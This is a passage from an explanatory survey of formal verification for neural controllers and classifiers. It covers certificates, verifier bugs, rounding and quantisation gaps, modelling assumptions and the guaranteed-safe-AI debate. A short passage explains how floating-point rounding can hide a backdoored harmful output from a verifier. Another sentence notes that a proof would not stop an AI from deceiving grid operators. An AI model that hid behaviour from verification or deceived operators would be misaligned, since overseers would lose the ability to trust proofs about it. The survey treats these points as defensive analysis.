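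To save time, the verifier replays only one concrete run for each abstract path, even though another run along the same path might be a real violation. The method is still complete, because every refinement splits a block and the number of states is finite.

The experiments used 27 networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and a time limit of 12 hours for each. The new method proved 14 of the networks safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, found violations in the same six but proved none safe. It was 10 to 22 times as fast as the new method on three of the unsafe networks, but took 11 to 190 times as long on the other three.

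The verifier first explored the abstract states that agreed with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this search order, it solved seven fewer problems.

*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tries to choose predicates that fit the network better. Its method uses a solver to find variables that can change without affecting the network's choice, then splits the block only on the remaining variables. This sometimes made verification faster, but no version was best overall.

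In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) consider controllers whose actions have random results, such as a block that sometimes falls. They compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the controller reaches an unsafe state from the worst permitted starting state.

A counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted risk. Suppose the limit is 30% and the abstraction has two unsafe paths from the same starting block, each with a probability of 20%. Both paths may be real but start in different concrete states, so neither state necessarily has a risk above 20%. In that case, the verifier has to split the starting block. Some counterexamples in the experiments contained more than 10,000 paths.

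The method finished on 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours, and in ten of those it found a risk of at least 95%. For one controller that stacks four blocks, it put the risk between 17% and 19%. On many of the unfinished problems, it had only narrowed the risk to between 10% and 100%, which is of little help. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32 problems.

### Neural safety certificates

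Following a system step by step becomes less precise over longer periods. A certificate avoids this because it requires proving one condition that must hold throughout a region of states. A Lyapunov function, for example, gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step, the system settles at the target.

For the system that halves *x* at each step, *V*(*x*) = *x*² is a Lyapunov function. The next state is 0.5*x*, so the condition is

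0.25*x*² < *x*² for every *x* other than 0.

This proves that *x* approaches zero over an unlimited period, and the verifier doesn't have to compute the state after any particular number of steps.

In a neural certificate, *V* is itself a network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how α,β-CROWN can combine the controller, the plant and the certificate into one formula and bound the change in *V* directly. The verifier first searches for a state where *V* does not fall. If it finds none, it bounds the change in *V* over the whole region, and divides the region if the bound is too weak. A common rule is to divide along the variable with the largest product of range width and slope in the linear bound.

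Keeping the dependence between terms matters here too. For *x* between −1 and 1, separate bounds put 0.25*x*² between 0 and 0.25 and *x*² between 0 and 1, so the change in *V* could seem as high as 0.25. Splitting the interval into pieces helps. Between 0.6 and 1, for example, 0.25*x*² is at most 0.25 and *x*² is at least 0.36, so the change is negative. But the pieces have to become shorter and shorter near zero, and no finite number of them reaches it.

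Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance. One example in the tutorial requires

*V*(next state) < 0.9 *V*(*x*) + 0.000001.

This guarantees that *V* keeps falling until it is about 0.00001. If *V* is *x*², the state gets to within about 0.003 of the target, but the proof does not show that it gets closer.

α,β-CROWN checks a box of states, but a trajectory might leave the box through a side even while *V* is falling. To prevent this, we choose a level ρ such that every state with *V* at most ρ lies inside the box. If *V* falls from each of these states, no trajectory that starts among them can leave. The verifier then has to prove that, for every state in the box, either *V* is above ρ or *V* falls. Requiring *V* to fall everywhere in the box would be too strict, since the controller may perform poorly in corners that these trajectories never enter.

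A barrier function applies the same idea to safety. It can be defined to be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may change it from zero or negative to positive. The states where it is zero or negative then form an invariant, like a loop invariant in a program.

Engineers still have to find a certificate. One method trains the certificate and the controller together and adds each counterexample to the training data. A check can fail even when the system is safe, because the candidate certificate may not satisfy the condition. The condition must also hold over a whole region, and dividing that region to check it takes a lot of computation when the plant has many variables.

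Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the work of verification rather than remove it, because a learned certificate is another network to verify. Engineers can also use certificates at run time to change or reject unsafe actions before the plant carries them out. Shielding, a related technique, can guarantee safety this way, but researchers have demonstrated it mainly on small problems with discrete states.

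## What a proof about the model says about the real system

Suppose a verifier has proved that a neural controller keeps a car on the road. Four premises connect this proof to a real car:

- the verifier made no mistake;
- the network and software in the proof behave like those in the car;
- the model of the surroundings includes everything that the wind, the road and the sensors can do;
- the property rules out the harm that people want to avoid.

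Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives an example of such a proof for a car on a road that extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. At every step a cross-wind changes speed unpredictably, and the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the speed of the wind. A sensor then measures the car's position, and a network *N* uses this reading and the previous one to change the car's velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

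Call the car's position *p*, its velocity *v* and the wind speed *w*. The sum *p* + *v* + *w* is where the car will be after the next step if the wind does not change. While this sum is between −2 and 2, a change of at most 1 in the wind cannot push the car past 3. If a step takes the car from *p* to *p*′ and the sensor readings are *s* and *s*′, the new sum is

2*p*′ − *p* + *N*(*s*′, *s*).

Each reading may be off by 0.25, so replacing the positions with readings changes this value by at most 0.75. It is therefore enough for a network verifier to prove that

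|*N*(*s*′, *s*) + 2*s*′ − *s*| < 1.25

for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, because 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. If the sum starts in range, it stays there, so the theorem covers a drive of any length.

### Bugs in verifiers

Neural network verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results from eight of the 13 tools.

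| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmark with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | hidden counterexamples (1) |

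The count includes both false proofs and violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug spoiled the tool's counterexamples. The totals do not separate the two kinds of error, so NeuralSAT may have given far fewer than 94 false proofs.

The competition can also miss false proofs, because it detects one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, and the next highest count was 123, from α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the queries for which an attack found one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition's results are not enough to confirm this.

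*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The researchers train each network to answer wrongly at chosen inputs and correctly almost everywhere else. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these networks, the proof must be false. Verifiers often try an attack before they attempt a proof, so the training also has to make the chosen inputs hard for attacks to find. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

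The competition now includes a benchmark of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in 2025 had a counterexample. Of the 60 queries in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples to 45 and gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results. A verifier that passes such a test may still have bugs, especially since these networks use only a few common kinds of layer.

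**Checkable proofs.** A verifier can also output its reasoning in a form that a smaller program can check. A counterexample is enough to show a violation, because anyone can run the network on it. A proof that no violation exists is longer because it has to cover every case into which the verifier split the problem.

In the small network from the section on bounds, one case has both neurons on, so *y* = 2*x*₁. Multiplying *x*₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives *y* ≤ 2, which rules out *y* > 2.5. For this case the proof only needs to include the multiplier, 2. A solver may take a long time to find good multipliers in a large network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

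Marabou can produce such proofs, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe. Its own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect the check too. Another checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs from every tool.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that a verifier that works on a simplified network needs two proofs. For the network that outputs 5*x* and its merged version, which outputs 6*x*, one proof shows that 6*x* is at most 7 and the other shows that 5*x* never exceeds 6*x*. Existing tools can produce the first proof. Elboher and colleagues propose the first method for producing the second, and call their work preliminary.

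**Proofs about the verifier itself.** Developers can also prove once that a verifier's rules are sound, as Agni does for part of the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that does this for neural network verifiers. It checks a verifier's mathematical rules for networks of any architecture, but would not detect a mistake in the GPU code that carries out those rules.

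As a simpler safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if no tool has found a counterexample to the property.

### Differences between the model and the running software

The software converts each position reading from road units before passing it to the car's network. It adds 4 and divides by 8, so readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become inputs from about 0.09 to 0.91. An engineer who gave the verifier the original limits would check the wrong inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap. Daggitt presents Vehicle, a specification language that lets engineers write the condition in road units and then translates it for the verifier.

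A similar mismatch arises when software encodes "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1. Verifiers often check the whole range between them because that is faster than checking each value. This over-approximates the possible values, so a proof is still valid, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither answer.

**Rounding.** Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function

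*x* / (|*x*| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the value of *x*/(*x* + 1) never falls as *x* rises from 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the value at 15 is 0.9375, but the value at about 15.000003 is only 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number just above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds this denominator up, which makes the quotient smaller.

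A designer can also use rounding to hide behaviour from a verifier. In exact arithmetic, 1 + 10⁹ − 10⁹ is 1. A computer that works from left to right with 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because these numbers are 64 apart near 10⁹ and so 1 + 10⁹ rounds to 10⁹. A designer could make a harmful output depend on that 0, and a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the output never occurs. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

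A proof with enough margin still holds after rounding. The small network's maximum is 2, so the limit of 2.5 holds if the total rounding error stays below 0.5. The engineer still has to prove a bound on that error, and the error depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not record this order, and some software chooses its method of calculation at run time.

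Counterexamples have the same problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs missed the required range by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that reported a proof. Their software also rounds, so the verdict in a borderline case may depend on the implementation.

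General software verifiers work on the code itself and can reason about rounding directly, but they are not yet good at verifying neural networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 C programs whose correct verdicts were known. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped. Most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared.

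Small devices often run a quantised version of a network, which replaces the original numbers with integers, typically of 8 bits. If the smallest step is 1/16, for instance, a weight of 0.37 is stored as the integer 6, which represents 6/16, or 0.375. A verifier can analyse the quantised network directly or bound how far its output may differ from the original network's. If the original network's output is at most 2 and the difference is at most 0.3, the quantised network's output is at most 2.3.

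In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) compute such bounds by carrying zonotopes through both networks and subtracting the results. A quantised neuron rounds its value and limits it to the permitted range of integers. Their analysis uses a single band for both operations, which adds one new factor to the zonotope instead of two.

On ACAS Xu networks, this method was almost 300 times as fast on average as an earlier one. Adding constraints to the zonotopes slowed the method down but made its error bounds about 70–85% narrower than the earlier method's for the two smallest input ranges. The earlier method was more precise for larger ranges.

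### Assumptions about the surroundings

The single pendulum in the 2026 control competition shows how one modelling choice can reverse a verification result. A network sets the pendulum's torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. The angle from upright starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller meets this requirement, but it fails in immrax's model, where the network adjusts the torque continuously. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run from one corner of the starting set that is still outside the required range after half a second.

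Both verdicts can be correct. Neither model is an over-approximation of the other, so a proof about one does not carry over to the other. A real controller may match neither model, because it takes time to compute and its clock may vary slightly.

An engineer could use a broader model in which the torque may depend on any state from the last 0.05 seconds. This model would include both systems, so the property would not hold for it. The engineer would then know that the controller's success depends on its exact timing. All these models also leave out friction.

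Broader assumptions make a property harder to prove. In the car example, suppose the wind speed can change by *W* per step instead of 1. The sum *p* + *v* + *w* must then stay within 3 − *W*, so the condition on the network becomes

|*N*(*s*′, *s*) + 2*s*′ − *s*| < 2.25 − *W*.

If *W* is 2, the limit on the right falls from 1.25 to 0.25. If *W* is 2.25, no network can meet the condition, so this proof fails for every controller.

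The proof does make the assumption explicit, so engineers can compare it with wind records and monitor it on the road. If a gauge measures a change greater than *W*, the car can slow down or hand over control. This helps only if the car reacts before the wind pushes it off the road, and it doesn't protect against effects the model leaves out, such as ice.

### Properties and what people mean by them

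A formal property stands in for something people care about, such as an image classifier not making absurd mistakes. No theorem guarantees that the property covers everything they have in mind.

A proof of local robustness covers only images in which the change to each pixel stays within a set limit. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can switch pixels along a sharp edge from black to white, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also does not cover fog or a different camera angle, though it does cover patterns of faint noise that may never occur unless someone creates them. Local robustness is a sensible property for protection against an attacker who can alter pixels slightly, but it is only a small part of what people mean by reliable vision.

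The proof also applies only to the images the verifier checked. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition. Engineers therefore approximate them with small regions around known examples. A proof for 10,000 test images does not cover the next picture a camera takes, although the share of test images on which the network is robust gives an estimate of how likely it is to be robust on that picture.

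With text, the formal property can be both too broad and too narrow. In the competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers, 662 of the 1,080 boxes around embedded paraphrases contain a counterexample. But a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample does not prove that the classifier would misread real text. A proof covers only the box, and some paraphrases may lie outside it. Even a classifier that recognised every question about whether a chatbot is human would not ensure that the chatbot answers truthfully.

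Researchers can bring a property closer to its intended meaning by adding a network that generates realistic changes to the input. In the distorted-digits benchmark, one network slants an image of a digit and another has to recognise the result. The verifier checks a range of settings for the first network, so the property covers slanted digits instead of arbitrary noise. Six tools settled all 72 queries. How well the proof applies to real handwriting depends on whether the first network produces the kinds of slant found there, which the tools do not verify.

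Rules written by engineers can avoid some of these problems. For example, the rule "Never output 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" has a plain meaning, and its inputs are physical measurements. But a network could satisfy this rule and still advise a turn in the wrong direction. Each rule excludes one kind of failure, so engineers have to anticipate the other kinds and write rules for them too.

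### Guarantees based on samples

For large networks, NNV and its successor, n2v, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead of a proof. Suppose a tool runs a network on 999 random inputs and measures how far each output is from a predicted value. It then draws one more input in the same way. The new input's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten largest. With at least 99% probability, it is therefore no larger than the tenth largest of the first 999.

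This argument works for networks with any number of layers because the tool does not have to approximate them. But it allows rare failures, and it holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the samples. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. A planted counterexample like those in *SoundnessBench* might occupy so little of the input range that a million random samples would miss it.

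The risk bounds from stochastic abstractions are different, because a verifier proves them from assumed probabilities and does not rely on samples.

SobolBox reports a property as proved if its samples and a search for extreme outputs reveal no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. A user who sees only the word "proved" could wrongly assume that the result covers every input.

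### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for advanced AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The paper argues that testing alone gives too little assurance if a failure could be catastrophic.

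The verifier can check a plan or a small controller that the AI produces without analysing the whole AI, just as it can check a loop invariant without verifying the large language model that proposed it. The proof still needs a world model and a specification.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that models of the physical world can be accurate enough for proofs about them to hold in reality. Proofs concern symbols, and the physical world is too complex to describe exactly. Engineers would also need accurate data about its current state. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of how it could act in a human body, which is far beyond current biology. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

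Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being exact, because it can allow for every plausible behaviour, as the car model allows for any sequence of small wind changes. This answers the demand for exactness, but someone still has to show that the model leaves out nothing important. A model broad enough to be trustworthy may also make it impossible to prove any useful action safe.

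*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) suggests keeping many candidate world models and weighting them by how well they explain the data. Before an action, the system estimates the risk using cautious models that are still plausible. This reduces dependence on a single model, but the guarantee requires the candidates to include the true model, or one that predicts the relevant harm equally well.

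Specifications are also difficult to write. Nobody has a formula for harm in general, so supporters often start with narrower rules. For an electricity grid, a rule might require voltage and frequency to stay within fixed limits. Proving that the rule holds could prevent many blackouts, but it would not stop an AI from deceiving the grid's operators, because a model of voltages and frequencies does not include the operators' beliefs.

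Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took up the proposal under Dalrymple's direction. It aimed to develop tools for building world models and proofs, and to try them in specific areas such as energy. This is more realistic than seeking a guarantee for a general-purpose AI, because tested models and agreed operating limits already exist for power grids.

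Current proofs about neural controllers cover much smaller systems, with at most 12 state variables in the 2026 control competition. Better verifiers and AI systems that write proofs could extend them to larger systems, but engineers would still need evidence, from outside the proof, that the world model and the specification are right.
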